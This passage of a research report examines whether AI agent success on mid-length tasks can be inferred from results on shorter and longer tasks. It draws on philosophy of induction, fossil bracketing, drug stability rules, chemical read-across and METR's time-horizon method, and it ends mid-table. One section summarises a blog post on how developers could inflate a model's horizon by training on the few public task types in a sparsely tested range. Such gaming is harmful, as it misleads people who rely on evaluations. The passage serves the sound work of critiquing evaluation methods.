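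The agent may instead solve whatever resembles its training examples. In that case, each example has a patch of solvable tasks around it, and tasks between two patches may not be solvable. Bonnasse-Gahot's experiments with image classifiers fit this explanation better, because distance to the nearest training example predicted correct answers better than position inside the hull did.

### A logic of intermediate cases

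Schockaert and Prade use conceptual spaces to justify a formal rule for cases that no existing rule covers. Their principle is that "intermediate conditions should lead to intermediate conclusions". In symbols, the argument runs:

- If β₁, then γ₁.
- If β₂, then γ₂.
- β* lies between β₁ and β₂.
- γ* includes everything between γ₁ and γ₂.
- Therefore, if β*, then γ*.

For example, suppose a medical guide recommends rest for nausea with a high fever and for nausea with no fever, but doesn't mention a mild fever. A mild fever is between the two, so the rule implies that rest is recommended for that as well. The rule also works when the results at the two ends are opposites. Schockaert and Prade place the outskirts of a city between the suburbs and the centre. If flats in the suburbs are basic and flats in the centre are very comfortable, then flats in the outskirts are somewhere in the range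 from basic to very comfortable.

This basic form of the rule assumes that the link between conditions and conclusions preserves order. A stronger form assumes that the link also preserves relative distance. If bungalows are medium-sized, mansions are very large and villas are halfway between them, the basic rule implies that villas are medium, large or very large, while the stronger rule implies that they are large. For the agent with opposed ends, the basic rule gives a range of 20 to 90 percent. The stronger rule gives 78 percent if the evaluator measures distance in minutes and 44 percent if they measure it in doublings.

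The logic requires the evaluator to state and defend the premise that the new task lies between the tested ones, though it adds no new numbers. When tasks have several features, an intermediate value for each feature isn't enough to establish that premise. Suppose the short tasks take 4 minutes and involve one file, while the long ones take 679 minutes and involve 20 files. On a straight line between them, a 2-hour task would involve about 4 files if time is measured in minutes, or about 14 if it is measured in doublings. A 2-hour task with 18 files is on neither line, although both of its features have intermediate values.

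Whether a case counts as intermediate also depends on how much detail its description includes. Schockaert and Prade, for example, placed red wines in a space according to the foods a website paired with them. When they reduced the space to five dimensions, Barbera fell between Chianti and Merlot. Since those wines have low or medium tannins, the rule implies that Barbera does too. They note that with fewer dimensions, more cases fall between others, which makes the reasoning less cautious. Likewise, an evaluator who describes tasks only by length will count every 2-hour task as between the ends.

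The most serious difficulty is that Schockaert and Prade intend this logic for categorisation rules, where the conclusion follows from the meaning of the condition, as when a studio flat counts as small. They contrast these rules with observations about the world. For example, heavy traffic in the morning and evening doesn't imply heavy traffic at midday, but if traffic is heavy in the early and late morning, it is reasonable to expect heavy traffic in mid-morning too. An agent's success rate on tasks of a given length is also an observation about the world, so their account supports the inference across a narrow gap much better than across one from 8 minutes to 8 hours.

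They suggest treating rules as categorisation rules by default and becoming more cautious if a contradiction appears. That is sensible when contradictions can appear. But an evaluator who tests nothing in the gap will never find one, and so would keep the default even if the agent failed every 2-hour task.

Some evidence also suggests that people reason this way. Osta Velez built a model of category-based induction using conceptual spaces, and reports that it predicts most known features of how people extend a property from some categories to others. This may help explain why conclusions about the middle seem so natural, though it doesn't show that they are usually correct.

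### Norton's material theory

In *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021), the philosopher of science John Norton argues that no general rule can justify such inferences. He starts with the oldest candidate, the rule that if some As are B, then all As are B. This rule correctly implies that all men are mortal because some are, but it also implies that all men are Greek. The first inference succeeds because members of a species tend to share biological traits like mortality, and no similar fact holds for nationality. Norton's slogan "All induction is local" means that facts about a particular subject justify inferences about it.

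The right background facts can justify a broad conclusion from a small sample. Marie Curie generalised about the crystals of radium chloride from a few specks of the only sample then known. According to Norton, this was justified by Haüy's principle, a nineteenth-century finding about which properties of a crystal carry over to other samples of the same substance.

Norton also discusses the puzzle "1, 3, 5, 7. What's next?", which has no non-trivial answer without background facts. The same is true when the missing number is in the middle. In the sequence 1, 3, __, 7, the missing number is 5 if the sequence lists the odd numbers, and 4 if each number from the third onwards is the sum of the two before it.

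On this view, the examples at the start of the report differ in strength because they rest on different facts. Sour milk doesn't become fresh again, so someone whose milk was fresh on Monday and sour on Friday can be sure that it turned only once. The surveyor needs to know how far granite usually extends and whether rivers tend to follow breaks in it. For the agent, a suitable fact might be that 2-hour tasks require only skills it has shown on both short and long tasks, in combinations no harder than those it has handled.

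One objection is that establishing these facts takes more induction. For example, whether a 2-hour task needs any new skill is itself a question about the middle. Even if that leads to a regress, the material theory is useful to an evaluator because it replaces a vague question about interpolation with specific questions they can investigate, such as what a 2-hour task involves. But it does not provide a formula for how much confidence a given fact justifies.

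### The extrapolator's circle

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can establish the necessary facts without making the original evidence pointless. The problem usually arises when researchers study one population to learn about another. They need to know that the two are alike in the ways that matter, but finding this out may require studying the second so thoroughly that the first study becomes unnecessary. Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks raised the difficulty in the 1990s, and Daniel Steel named it the extrapolator's circle.

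For the evaluator, the two ends are the study population and the gap is the target. To justify using the end results, the evaluator has to show that 2-hour tasks are like the tested ones in the relevant ways. The most direct way to show this is to run the agent on some 2-hour tasks, but that would answer the client's question without the end results.

One way to avoid the circle is to assume that a result carries over unless there are compelling reasons to think otherwise. Reiss (2018) argues in *Against external validity* that this strategy is either empty or unreliable. What researchers have studied always differs in some way from what they want to know about, so if any difference counts as a reason, the strategy never supports a conclusion. If only compelling reasons count, it supports many bad conclusions, because researchers often have no idea whether a difference matters. Reiss allows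 exceptions for overwhelming effects. For example, a parachute prevents injury so effectively that differences in people's bones hardly matter.

Steel's own solution is comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out the steps by which a cause produces its effect in the population they can study. They then compare that population with the target population, but only at the steps where the two are likely to differ. They can skip many of the earlier steps because differences there would also show up in later ones. If the later steps match, the researchers can infer that the cause has the same effect in the target population without learning everything about it.

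Suppose an agent works on programming tasks by reading the instructions, making a plan, writing code and testing it. The evaluator suspects that the agent loses track of its plan on 2-hour tasks. If it does, the code should show signs of this, so the evaluator can examine the code and ignore the planning stage. But if the evaluator has to run whole 2-hour tasks to get that code, they will also learn whether the agent passes, which makes the inference unnecessary. Process tracing saves work only if the evaluator can check the doubtful step separately, for instance by giving the agent a half-finished 2-hour project and asking what remains to be done.

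Reiss mainly criticizes process tracing for requiring too much knowledge. In biology, researchers often don't understand the mechanism behind an accepted causal claim, or learn it only much later. Steel concedes that mechanisms in the social sciences are even harder to understand. AI agents present a similar problem, because an evaluator can read an agent's written steps without knowing what inside the model produced them. Francesco Guala (2010), in *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing*, calls Steel's account the best analysis so far, but suggests that some extrapolations may succeed without process tracing.

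Reiss recommends starting with a hypothesis about the target and asking what evidence would establish it, instead of starting with a study and asking how far its results extend. An evaluator who took this advice would start with the client's 2-hour tasks. Results on short and long tasks might still be useful, but they need not be the main evidence just because they already exist.

### How much the ends still matter

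Khosrowi (2021), in *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?*, points out that the circle can also be a matter of degree. He calls the more general problem the extrapolator's bind, which arises when an inference needs supporting evidence so strong that the original results add little or nothing. One can judge how relevant those results still are by asking how much the conclusion, or confidence in it, would change without them.

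The two invented agents show that the bind is worse for opposed ends. Suppose the evaluator runs ten 2-hour tasks, and the agent with opposed ends passes five. From those ten tasks alone, the exact 95 percent interval for its 2-hour success rate is 19 to 81 percent. The 60 end results, together with monotonicity, gave a range of about 6 to 97 percent. That range contains the whole of the new interval, so the end results no longer narrow the bounds.

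If the agent with matching ends passes nine of the ten new tasks, those tasks alone give an interval of about 55 to nearly 100 percent. The end results and monotonicity gave a range of 68 to 99 percent, so they still raise the lower limit by about 13 points, provided the evaluator trusts monotonicity. Without the end results, the evaluator would need 18 passes in about 20 two-hour tasks to reach the same lower limit.

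Khosrowi lists four conditions for a successful extrapolation. It must answer the question asked, have enough justification, turn out to be accurate, and leave the original evidence relevant. A range of 6 to 97 percent is easy to justify but hardly answers the client's question, while a single figure of 45 percent answers it with much less justification. Accuracy becomes clear only afterwards, but repeated errors count against a method. An evaluator can look for such errors with earlier agents that have been tested at every length, by hiding the middle results, predicting them from the ends, and comparing the predictions with the real results. Gap splits test neural networks in a similar way.

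### Priors and simplicity

Another approach is to use probability. Ord notes that interpolation and extrapolation can both be forms of Bayesian inference. As with a Gaussian process, the evaluator starts with a prior, a probability for each possible curve before seeing any results, and then gives more weight to the curves that predicted the results well. The method is the same for untested cases in the middle and beyond the ends.

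For two hypotheses, Bayes' theorem states that

odds after the results = odds before × (chance of the results under the first hypothesis ÷ chance under the second).

One hypothesis might be that the agent does well throughout, and another that it does well at both ends but badly in between. Both predict good results at the ends with equal probability, so the fraction is 1 and those results don't change the odds. An evaluator who thought the first hypothesis nine times as likely as the second would still think so after a thousand passes at each end.

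Good results at the ends can still raise confidence that a system will do well in the middle, by making some alternatives less likely. Suppose there are three kinds of agent. A steady agent does well on short, middle and long tasks. A patchy agent has an independent 50 percent chance of doing well in each range. A dipping agent does well at both ends and badly in the middle. All steady and dipping agents would do well at both ends, but only a quarter of patchy ones would. The table shows how three evaluators with different priors would respond to such results.

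| Prior for steady, patchy, dipping | Chance of a good middle before | Chance of a good middle after | Chance of a dipping agent after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 15%, 5% | 88% | 92% | 6% |
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 68% | 76% | 15% |
| 20%, 40%, 40% | 40% | 36% | 57% |

The first two evaluators become more confident about the middle because the results make a patchy agent less likely. The third becomes slightly less confident, since most of the agents that would have produced those results are dipping ones. All three now assign a higher probability to a dipping agent. They have all applied Bayes' theorem correctly, so they can settle their disagreement only by discussing their priors or by testing the middle.

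Norton makes this complaint about Bayesian methods in general. He writes that Bayes' theorem has "a voracious appetite for prior probabilities and likelihoods", which have to come from outside the calculation. In his view, a prudent or malicious choice of them determines the answer more than the mathematics does. He adds that if people may choose their priors freely, the resulting probabilities mix the support from the evidence with people's initial opinions.

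A common prior gives simpler curves more weight. Ord argues that we have little hope of identifying the right curve unless it is among the simplest, because fewer simple curves than complex ones fit the results. When the results at both ends match, this prior favours a level line, and so supports expecting similar results in the middle.

When the results at the two ends are opposed, simplicity doesn't determine a single prediction for the middle. The straight lines in minutes and in doublings are equally simple, but their predictions for 2-hour tasks differ widely. Goodman's problem also arises again, because how simple a hypothesis looks depends on the language used to describe it. An evaluator who records whether attempts prail can describe the agent with a dip more simply than the agent without one.

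Norton treats simplicity as a surrogate for background facts. On his account, preferring a simple curve works when facts about the subject make simple curves likely. For AI agents, the most relevant facts would be results from similar agents tested throughout the range. If 50 earlier agents did well at both ends and 2 of them did badly in between, then 4 percent is a reasonable first estimate of the chance that a new agent with good results at both ends will do badly in between. The estimate would be much less reasonable if the developer had trained the new agent very differently.

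## How do biology and drug testing justify conclusions about intermediate cases?

Palaeontologists, drug companies and toxicologists regularly draw conclusions about untested cases from cases on either side of them. In line with Norton's material theory, each group justifies this with facts about its own subject and has worked out when those facts stop applying. Palaeontologists leave the middle untested because they have no living dinosaurs to examine. Drug companies could test every product but want to run fewer tests, and toxicologists also want to use fewer animals.

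### Dinosaurs between birds and crocodiles

Hearts and other soft parts rarely fossilise, so palaeontologists infer what they were like by comparing an extinct animal with living relatives on both sides of it in the family tree. *The Extant Phylogenetic Bracket and The Importance of Reconstructing Soft Tissues* (Witmer, 1995) set out the standard version of this method ("extant" means still living). For Tyrannosaurus, the living relatives are birds and crocodiles. Both have four-chambered hearts, so Tyrannosaurus probably had one too.

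The axis here is a family tree instead of a scale. The line leading to crocodiles split off first, and the line leading to Tyrannosaurus later split from the one leading to birds. The last common ancestor of birds and crocodiles was therefore also an ancestor of Tyrannosaurus. If that animal had a four-chambered heart and its descendants kept it, Tyrannosaurus had one too. Two species of bird would not form a bracket, because their last common ancestor lived after the Tyrannosaurus line had split off and might have had traits that Tyrannosaurus never had.

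The inference fails when separate lines evolve the same trait independently, which is called convergence. Palaeontology Online's *Phylogenetic bracketing* gives convergence as the alternative to inheritance from a shared ancestor. For example, birds and bats both have wings, but their last common ancestor, which was also an ancestor of humans, had none. Using birds and bats as a bracket would lead to the conclusion that humans have wings. Biologists can tell that the two kinds of wing evolved separately because birds fly with feathers and bats with skin stretched between long fingers.

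The inference also fails if the extinct animal's own line lost the trait. Geckos and iguanas both inherited four legs from an ancestor they share with snakes, but snakes later lost theirs.

Witmer grades these inferences by how many of the living relatives have the trait. He adds a prime (′) to the grade if the trait leaves no trace on bone.

| Living relatives with the trait | Trait leaves a trace on bone | Trait leaves no trace |
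|---|---|---|
| Both | Level I: eyeballs in Tyrannosaurus | Level I′: a four-chambered heart in Tyrannosaurus |
| One | Level II: air sacs in the bones of Tyrannosaurus | Level II′: warm blood in Tyrannosaurus |
| Neither | Level III: horns in Triceratops | Level III′: live birth in Apatosaurus |

Support from the living relatives weakens from the top row to the bottom, and each inference in the right-hand column is less secure than the one to its left. It is unclear whether a level I′ inference is stronger or weaker than a level II one. Among the living relatives, only birds have air sacs in their bones, but the cavities in Tyrannosaurus vertebrae look so much like those of birds that the inference that Tyrannosaurus had air sacs too is fairly strong. No living bird or crocodile has horns, but nobody doubts that Triceratops did, because the fossils show them. Evidence from the animal itself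 can therefore outweigh evidence from the bracket.

The bracket is much less useful when only one relative has the trait and fossils don't preserve it. For example, birds are warm-blooded and crocodiles are not. The bird line might have become warm-blooded before or after Tyrannosaurus split from it, and either history requires only one change, so the comparison doesn't show whether Tyrannosaurus was warm-blooded.

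A hypothetical calculation shows how much the method depends on traits changing slowly. The family tree has four branches. Two start at the common ancestor, with one leading to crocodiles and the other to a later split. The other two start at that split and lead to Tyrannosaurus and birds. Suppose a trait has the same chance of appearing or disappearing along each branch, and that the common ancestor had a 50% chance of having it.

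| Chance of a change per branch | Chance Tyrannosaurus had it, if both relatives do | Chance Tyrannosaurus had it, if only birds do |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 65% |
| 30% | 61% | 55% |

Matching relatives provide strong evidence when a trait rarely changes, but almost none when it changes often. The assumed rate of change plays the same role as the cap on the AI agent's success rate. Biologists can estimate this rate from how often similar traits have changed elsewhere in the tree.

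Researchers sometimes use extinct relatives too, which lets them study more animals but makes one inference depend on others. Until 2014, they knew the large dinosaur Spinosaurus mainly from pieces of its skull and backbone, and they assumed it had long, strong hind legs like its relatives Baryonyx and Suchomimus. A find that year included relatively weak hind legs, and the researchers who described it concluded that the animal lived mainly in water. Body shape is often, but not always, similar across a large group of animals. Hooper Museum's *Soft Tissues* warns that such errors grow because palaeontologists base many further conclusions about extinct animals on their inferences about soft tissue.

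### Testing only the strongest and weakest versions of a drug

Drug companies have to show how long a product remains usable in storage. Guideline Q1D from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which sets common technical standards for drug regulators, lets companies test only the extremes of a product range, an approach called bracketing. The European text is in the European Medicines Agency's *Bracketing and Matrixing designs for Stability Testing of Drug Substances* (2002).

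In the guideline's example, a company makes a product in strengths of 50, 75 and 100 mg and sells each in containers of 15, 100 and 500 ml. With three batches of each strength, there are 27 combinations to test. Bracketing leaves out the 75 mg strength and the 100 ml container, so the company tests only 12 combinations. If it tests each one at eight points over three years, it runs 96 tests instead of 216.

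The justification comes from how the company makes the product. When capsules of different strengths contain different amounts of the same powder blend, a 75 mg capsule has the same ingredients in the same proportions as the 50 mg and 100 mg ones. If the proportions change with strength, the company needs further evidence, such as earlier batches showing that the different strengths deteriorate in similar ways. If the strengths contain different inactive ingredients, companies generally should not use bracketing.

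The company must also show that the strengths, container sizes or fills "selected for testing are indeed the extremes". Under the guideline, a company should not assume that the largest and smallest containers are the extremes when both the container size and the amount inside vary. It should instead compare properties that could affect stability, such as wall thickness, the ratio of surface area to volume, and how much water vapour gets in per dose.

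Suppose a company puts 30 tablets in a 15 ml bottle, 30 in a 100 ml bottle and 500 in a 500 ml bottle. If the bottles have the same shape and wall thickness, the moisture that gets in is proportional to their surface area. Each tablet in the 100 ml bottle is then exposed to about 3.5 times as much moisture as one in the 15 ml bottle, and nearly 6 times as much as one in the 500 ml bottle. The middle bottle is therefore the worst case, and testing only the other two would miss it.

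If the two extremes differ in stability, the company must treat the intermediate products as no more stable than the worse extreme. If one extreme lasts 36 months and the other 24, the company can't assign anything in between a shelf life of more than 24 months. This rule is for making a safe decision, not for estimating when the 75 mg strength will actually deteriorate. Like convexity, it only requires that the middle be no worse than the worse end. As a result, people may throw away drugs that are still good.

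For the AI agent that passes 90 percent of short tasks and 20 percent of long ones, the same rule would let a client count on a pass rate of no more than 20 percent on 2-hour tasks. That is sensible for a client deciding whether to rely on the agent, but for a client worried about misuse, the cautious figure is 90 percent, because a more capable agent could do more harm.

Q1D also describes an alternative, matrixing, in which a company tests different subsets of its products at different times. In one of the guideline's examples, the company tests three batches of all nine combinations of strength and container. Each batch skips one or two of the dates between the start and the end of the study, and the three batches of a combination skip different dates. The company can fill in the missing results by assuming that the product changes in a straight line over time. It needs earlier data to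 justify skipping tests. Matrixing is suitable when those data show little variability, needs a statistical justification when they show a moderate amount, and is ruled out when they show a lot.

ICH has since replaced Q1D and the other older stability guidelines with a consolidated Q1 guideline, according to the European Medicines Agency's *ICH Q1 guideline on stability testing of drug substances and drug products*. ICH released a draft in April 2025 with an annex on bracketing and matrixing. RAPS's *ICH adopts Q1 guideline on stability testing* reports that ICH published the final version on 26 November 2026, with several changes from the draft, and that regulators can now implement it.

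### Filling in missing values for chemicals

Toxicologists have safety data for some chemicals but not for others that closely resemble them. In a method called read-across, they predict the missing values from the data they have. EU law lets companies predict a substance's properties "by interpolation" from reference substances in the same group (REACH Online, *Grouping of substances and read-across approach*).

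The OECD's *Guidance on Grouping of Chemicals, Second Edition* (2014) explains how to form such groups, which it calls categories. The OECD is an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that develops shared methods for testing chemicals. The members of a category might differ only in the length of their carbon chains, so chain length is the axis. A toxicologist can then estimate the toxicity of a chemical with eight carbon atoms from the toxicity of those with six and ten.

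The OECD argues that the uncertainty of interpolation and extrapolation depends on how robust the category is, meaning how many members it has and how much data there is on each. Interpolation is preferred because people perceive extrapolation as less reliable, but without a clear trend the two are "equally uncertain". This agrees with King and Zeng's ceiling on model dependence, which is also no lower for a point just because it lies between the data.

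Toxicologists need measured results for at least three similar chemicals to establish a trend, so one result at each end is not enough. They also need a reason to expect the trend, such as evidence that the chemicals act on the body in the same way. The OECD adds that a trend depends on the choice and quality of the variable that orders the chemicals. Chain length might suit one effect but not another, so toxicologists have to justify the prediction separately for each effect. For example, the aliphatic thiols with two to four carbon atoms are equally hazardous to human health but behave differently in the environment.

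The OECD's most useful example for a bracketing inference is a series of chemicals whose toxicity to aquatic life increases with chain length, from two carbon atoms to twelve. Beyond twelve, the chemicals show no short-term toxicity because too little of them dissolves in water. A toxicologist who tested only the chemicals with two and fourteen carbon atoms would be comparing the least toxic of the two-to-twelve range with one that shows no short-term toxicity. They might reasonably conclude that the chemicals in between were fairly harmless, but the most toxic ones are there. Taking the worse of the two extremes, as drug companies do, would still underestimate the toxicity in the middle.

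A toxicologist who knew that longer chains are less soluble would have a reason to look for such a peak. The OECD calls the point where a trend changes a breakpoint, and recommends splitting the category there or limiting it to the range where the trend holds. The breakpoint can also depend on which effect is measured. Among alcohols with 6 to 22 carbon atoms, short-term aquatic toxicity stops at 13 or 14 carbon atoms, but long-term toxicity continues up to about 15.

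A single chemical in a series can also break the pattern. Hexane has six carbon atoms, between pentane's five and heptane's seven. But the body converts hexane into a toxic substance, hexane-2,5-dione, while it converts pentane into an alcohol. Chain length alone would not be enough to predict this difference. The OECD advises toxicologists not to discard such outliers automatically, because explaining them may show how the chemicals work and which predictions are reliable.

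The ends may be unusual too. The smallest member of a series often behaves differently from the rest. Methyl alcohol, for example, behaves differently from ethyl alcohol. A toxicologist who uses the smallest member as one end of a bracket may therefore be relying on a chemical that is unlike even its neighbours.

Toxicologists can often check a prediction without running the full animal test. If they expect an untested chemical to irritate the skin, a simple laboratory test may be enough to confirm it. This test costs much less and still provides evidence about the middle case itself, so it is a practical way out of the extrapolator's circle.

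Real cases don't always have data on both sides. In one case that the Nordic Council of Ministers reviewed, assessors predicted the effects of isobutylparaben, a preservative, from those of butylparaben, which has a very similar structure. They used four parabens with shorter chains as evidence of a trend. All of these chemicals were about the same size as isobutylparaben or smaller, so no data from larger chemicals supported the trend. The OECD defines a prediction from similar chemicals as an extrapolation unless those chemicals lie on both sides of the target.

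OECD's *Guidance on Grouping of Chemicals, Third Edition* puts more emphasis on biological mechanisms and describes new ways to measure how well read-across performs. These measurements matter because a plausible mechanism can still lead to wrong predictions, and only comparing predictions with real results can show how often.

### What the three practices have in common

| | Extinct animals | Drug stability | Chemical safety |
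|---|---|---|---|
| Axis | Position in the family tree | Strength, container size or fill | Often chain length |
| End groups | Living relatives on both sides | The extreme products | Tested chemicals on both sides |
| Reason to expect a similar middle | Inheritance from a common ancestor | The same formulation and type of container | Similar structure and action on the body |
| What would undermine it | Signs of separate evolution or loss | An intermediate product that is the real extreme | A breakpoint or an unexplained outlier |
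| Response to opposed ends | Look for traces on the fossil | Use the shelf life of the worse extreme | Look for a trend or split the category |

In all three practices, a known mechanism links the middle cases to the ends, and people know what observations would show that the link had failed. The drug company usually has the strongest case, because it made the intermediate product and can ensure that it contains the same ingredients. Palaeontologists and toxicologists have to discover how their cases are related, and are more likely to miss something.

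The practices differ most when the results at the two ends conflict, though none of them interpolates from those two results alone. Palaeontologists look for evidence on the fossil, drug companies settle for a safe limit, and toxicologists interpolate only once they have enough results to establish a trend.

An evaluator of AI agents can order tasks by how long they take people, and has results from both ends of that range and sometimes results from earlier agents that could reveal a trend. Unlike a palaeontologist, they can also test the middle directly. But they have no established mechanism that links success on 2-hour tasks to success on 4-minute and 11-hour ones. New models often inherit their design and training methods from earlier ones, which may justify comparing an agent with its predecessors, but tasks of different lengths have no such common origin. The evaluator also usually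 can't show that the shortest and longest tasks are the extremes in everything that affects success. A 2-hour task might involve more files or less familiar software than an 11-hour one, just as the middle bottle might let in the most moisture.

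## How well do METR's time horizons cover thinly tested task lengths?

METR orders tasks by how long they take people, as the invented evaluator does, and reduces each model's results to a single length. Unlike that evaluator, METR has tested tasks across the whole range, from one second to more than 20 hours. But some lengths have far fewer tasks than others, and the best models in 2025 went from mostly passing to mostly failing as task length increased through one of these thinly tested ranges. METR's estimates there relied heavily on results from much shorter and longer tasks, so they are partly bracketing inferences. METR publishes its data, and critics and METR staff have tested how much the estimates depend on the curve fitted to the results.

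### From attempts to a horizon

METR introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the task length, measured in skilled-human working time, at which a model would succeed half the time. METR's early 2026 suite has 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. Of these, 66 are very short, specially written tasks called SWAA, 157 are programming, machine-learning and cybersecurity problems from HCAST, and 5 are AI research engineering problems from RE-Bench.

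For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work, times them, and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If it has no successful time for a task, a researcher estimates the length. A model then attempts each task several times, typically eight, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.

METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results. For a task of length t, the chance of success is

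p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t))).

Here h is the model's 50% horizon and β is the steepness of its curve. A success rate of 80 percent means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is the length at which β(ln h − ln t) = ln 4. Solving for t gives

80% horizon = h · (1/4)^(1/β).

METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. These imply a β of about 0.6, and the resulting curve gives success rates of 98 percent on 1-minute tasks, 74 percent on 2-hour tasks and 37 percent on 30-hour tasks. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so it doesn't test the range where the curve falls below 37 percent.

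METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. It weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as 4 unrelated ones. To get the confidence interval, it repeats the fit many times on random resamples of the families, the tasks within them and the attempts at each task. The interval therefore includes uncertainty from which tasks happen to be in the suite, but not from the possibility that the logistic curve is the wrong shape.

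### How 5-minute tasks move a 12-hour estimate

In log-odds, METR's curve is the straight line β(ln h − ln t), which reaches zero when the task length t equals the horizon h. Results at any length help determine this line, which is useful when few tasks lie near the horizon. Results on tasks of a few minutes therefore also affect a horizon estimate of 12 hours.

Unexpected failures on easy tasks influence the fit most. Each failure adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of failure. The penalty is 0.7 for a task with a predicted success rate of 50 percent, but 6.9, ten times as much, for one with a predicted rate of 99.9 percent. Models do sometimes fail very easy tasks, and the large penalties flatten the fitted curve so that it no longer predicts near-certain success on short tasks. A flatter curve is also higher on long tasks, so it crosses 50 percent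 at a longer task length.

METR's time horizon estimates for long tasks depend partly on results from short ones. METR showed this by changing every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success and refitting the curve for Claude Opus 4.6. The model's 50% horizon, which is the main estimate, fell from 12 hours to 9 even though no result had been made worse. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. No other model's 50% horizon fell substantially. METR thinks this is probably because Opus 4.6 was the closest to the end of the task suite, where there are too few failures on long tasks to hold the curve down.

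An error that METR corrected in March 2026 had a similar effect. Its software included a penalty on steep slopes, which made all the curves slightly too flat. A flatter curve through the middle of the data crosses the 50% success level further from the middle, so the penalty tended to make weak models' horizons too short and strong models' horizons too long. Removing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

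### Fourteen tasks between one and four hours

The best-known criticism of METR's coverage is *How to game the METR plot*, a blog post about the original suite. METR estimated that the best models of 2025 had horizons of 1 to 4 hours, but the suite had only 14 tasks of that length.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when METR published its method, shows how a few tasks can affect the fitted curve. It succeeded on about 60 percent of attempts at tasks of 1 to 2 hours, give or take 15 points, but on none at 2 to 4 hours, a range with only six tasks. METR put the model's 50% horizon at 59 minutes, although its observed success rate was above 50 percent for tasks up to twice that long. The curve fell steeply to fit the failures at 2 to 4 hours, so it ran below the 95 percent confidence intervals for both the 30-to-60-minute tasks and the 1-to-2-hour tasks.

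Six tasks are too few to show that a model cannot do tasks of 2 to 4 hours. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do 30 percent of all such tasks, it would still fail all six in a random sample about 12 percent of the time. Making eight attempts at each task would not help much, since whatever makes a task hard affects every attempt at it. The six tasks were also similar. Most were cybersecurity contests, in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The post suggests that Anthropic may have avoided training on such problems because the skill is dangerous. If that speculation is right, the zero success rate reflects the subject of the tasks more than their length.

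The same post argues that developers could easily raise a model's time horizon, even unintentionally. HCAST's task descriptions are public, and many of the tasks in the thinly tested range are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning problems, which developers already have commercial reasons to train on. Because the range has only 14 tasks, passing one or two more would noticeably lengthen the horizon. A reader would then conclude that the model can do 2-hour work in general, when it had learned only a few kinds of 2-hour task.

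### Replies from METR's staff

A METR employee, speaking personally, replied in the comments that the growth in horizons does not depend on the logistic curve. The employee had fitted straight lines in log task length instead and found that horizons still grew exponentially, though some of the lines fitted very badly. The employee attributed the trend to tasks being spread roughly evenly over the logarithm of length, models' raw scores rising at a roughly steady rate, and models fairly consistently doing worse on longer tasks.

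Another commenter had already redone the analysis with local linear regression, which estimates the success rate at each length using only tasks of about that length. The commenter tested lengths of 1 minute, 2 minutes, 3 minutes and so on, and kept every length at which the data did not rule out a 50 percent success rate. These lengths formed a 95 percent confidence set for each model's horizon, and the commenter used the median of the set as the estimate. The overall trend was similar to METR's, but the intervals were generally a bit wider. The commenter explained that this was because local regression can use only nearby results to locate the 50 percent point, while METR's curve also uses distant ones.

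These checks defend the trend well. Horizons have grown so much since 2019 that doubling or halving one estimate barely changes the trend line. At METR's long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, a twofold error shifts the date at which models reach a given task length by seven months. In an essay for METR, one of the original paper's main authors also treats the slope of the trend as the important result, and says that the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, estimated at 4 hours 49 minutes, could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5.

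But the client who asks about 2-hour tasks needs one model's success rate at that length, and the trend's stability doesn't help much with that. One commenter proposed taking the horizon directly from the grouped results, as the start of the first range of task lengths where a model's success rate falls below 50 percent. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that would probably give 2 hours, double METR's figure, from the same data.

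The post also claims that a horizon adds little to an ordinary test score. Its author fixed β at 0.7 for every model, used only each model's overall accuracy, and got much the same trend. This calculation would give the same horizon to a model with the same accuracy that passed the long tasks and failed the short ones. It works because models usually do better on shorter tasks, which is the assumption of monotonicity. The rank correlation between human time and models' average success was −0.90 across all the tasks and −0.71 without the very short SWAA tasks. One of the people who built the suite pointed out that a correlation naturally weakens somewhat when the range of lengths shrinks. But −0.71 is the relevant figure for a client with 2-hour tasks, and it leaves room for many exceptions.

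### More tasks at the long end

In January 2026, METR released a revised suite, adding 73 tasks and removing 15, raising the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks of 8 hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had timed people successfully on only 5 of those 31 and estimated the lengths of the rest.

The table shows three models' 50% horizons under both suites, with 95 percent intervals in brackets, all in minutes.

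| Model | Original suite | Revised suite |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 (32 to 106) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) |

The added long tasks made the most difference for Opus 4.5, whose upper limit fell from 21 hours to 12. Failures on long tasks keep a strong model's upper limit down, and the original suite produced few of them. GPT-5's estimate rose by 55 percent, mainly because of the new mix of tasks and chance variation between runs. The new estimate was inside the old interval, so the change was within the uncertainty already reported.

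In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) tested the shape of the curve on 228 tasks and 26 models. He replaced the straight line in log-odds with a spline, a flexible curve made of joined pieces, and used item-response theory, a method from educational testing, to estimate how hard each task is. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but elsewhere it rose at a nearly constant rate with each doubling of task length. Where difficulty is flat, a small improvement in ability lengthens the time horizon a lot. He concludes that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

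His horizon estimates also did better than METR's when he scored the models' predictions on held-out data. His result is fairly reassuring for tasks of 1 to 4 hours, where METR's straight line is close to right. It is less reassuring about assuming a constant effect per doubling in general, because that assumption failed over nearly four doublings in a range where tests were comparatively easy to make.

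### Reanalysing Claude Opus 4.6

In a March 2026 note, METR examined how much the horizons would change under other reasonable analysis choices. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Analysis | 50% horizon |
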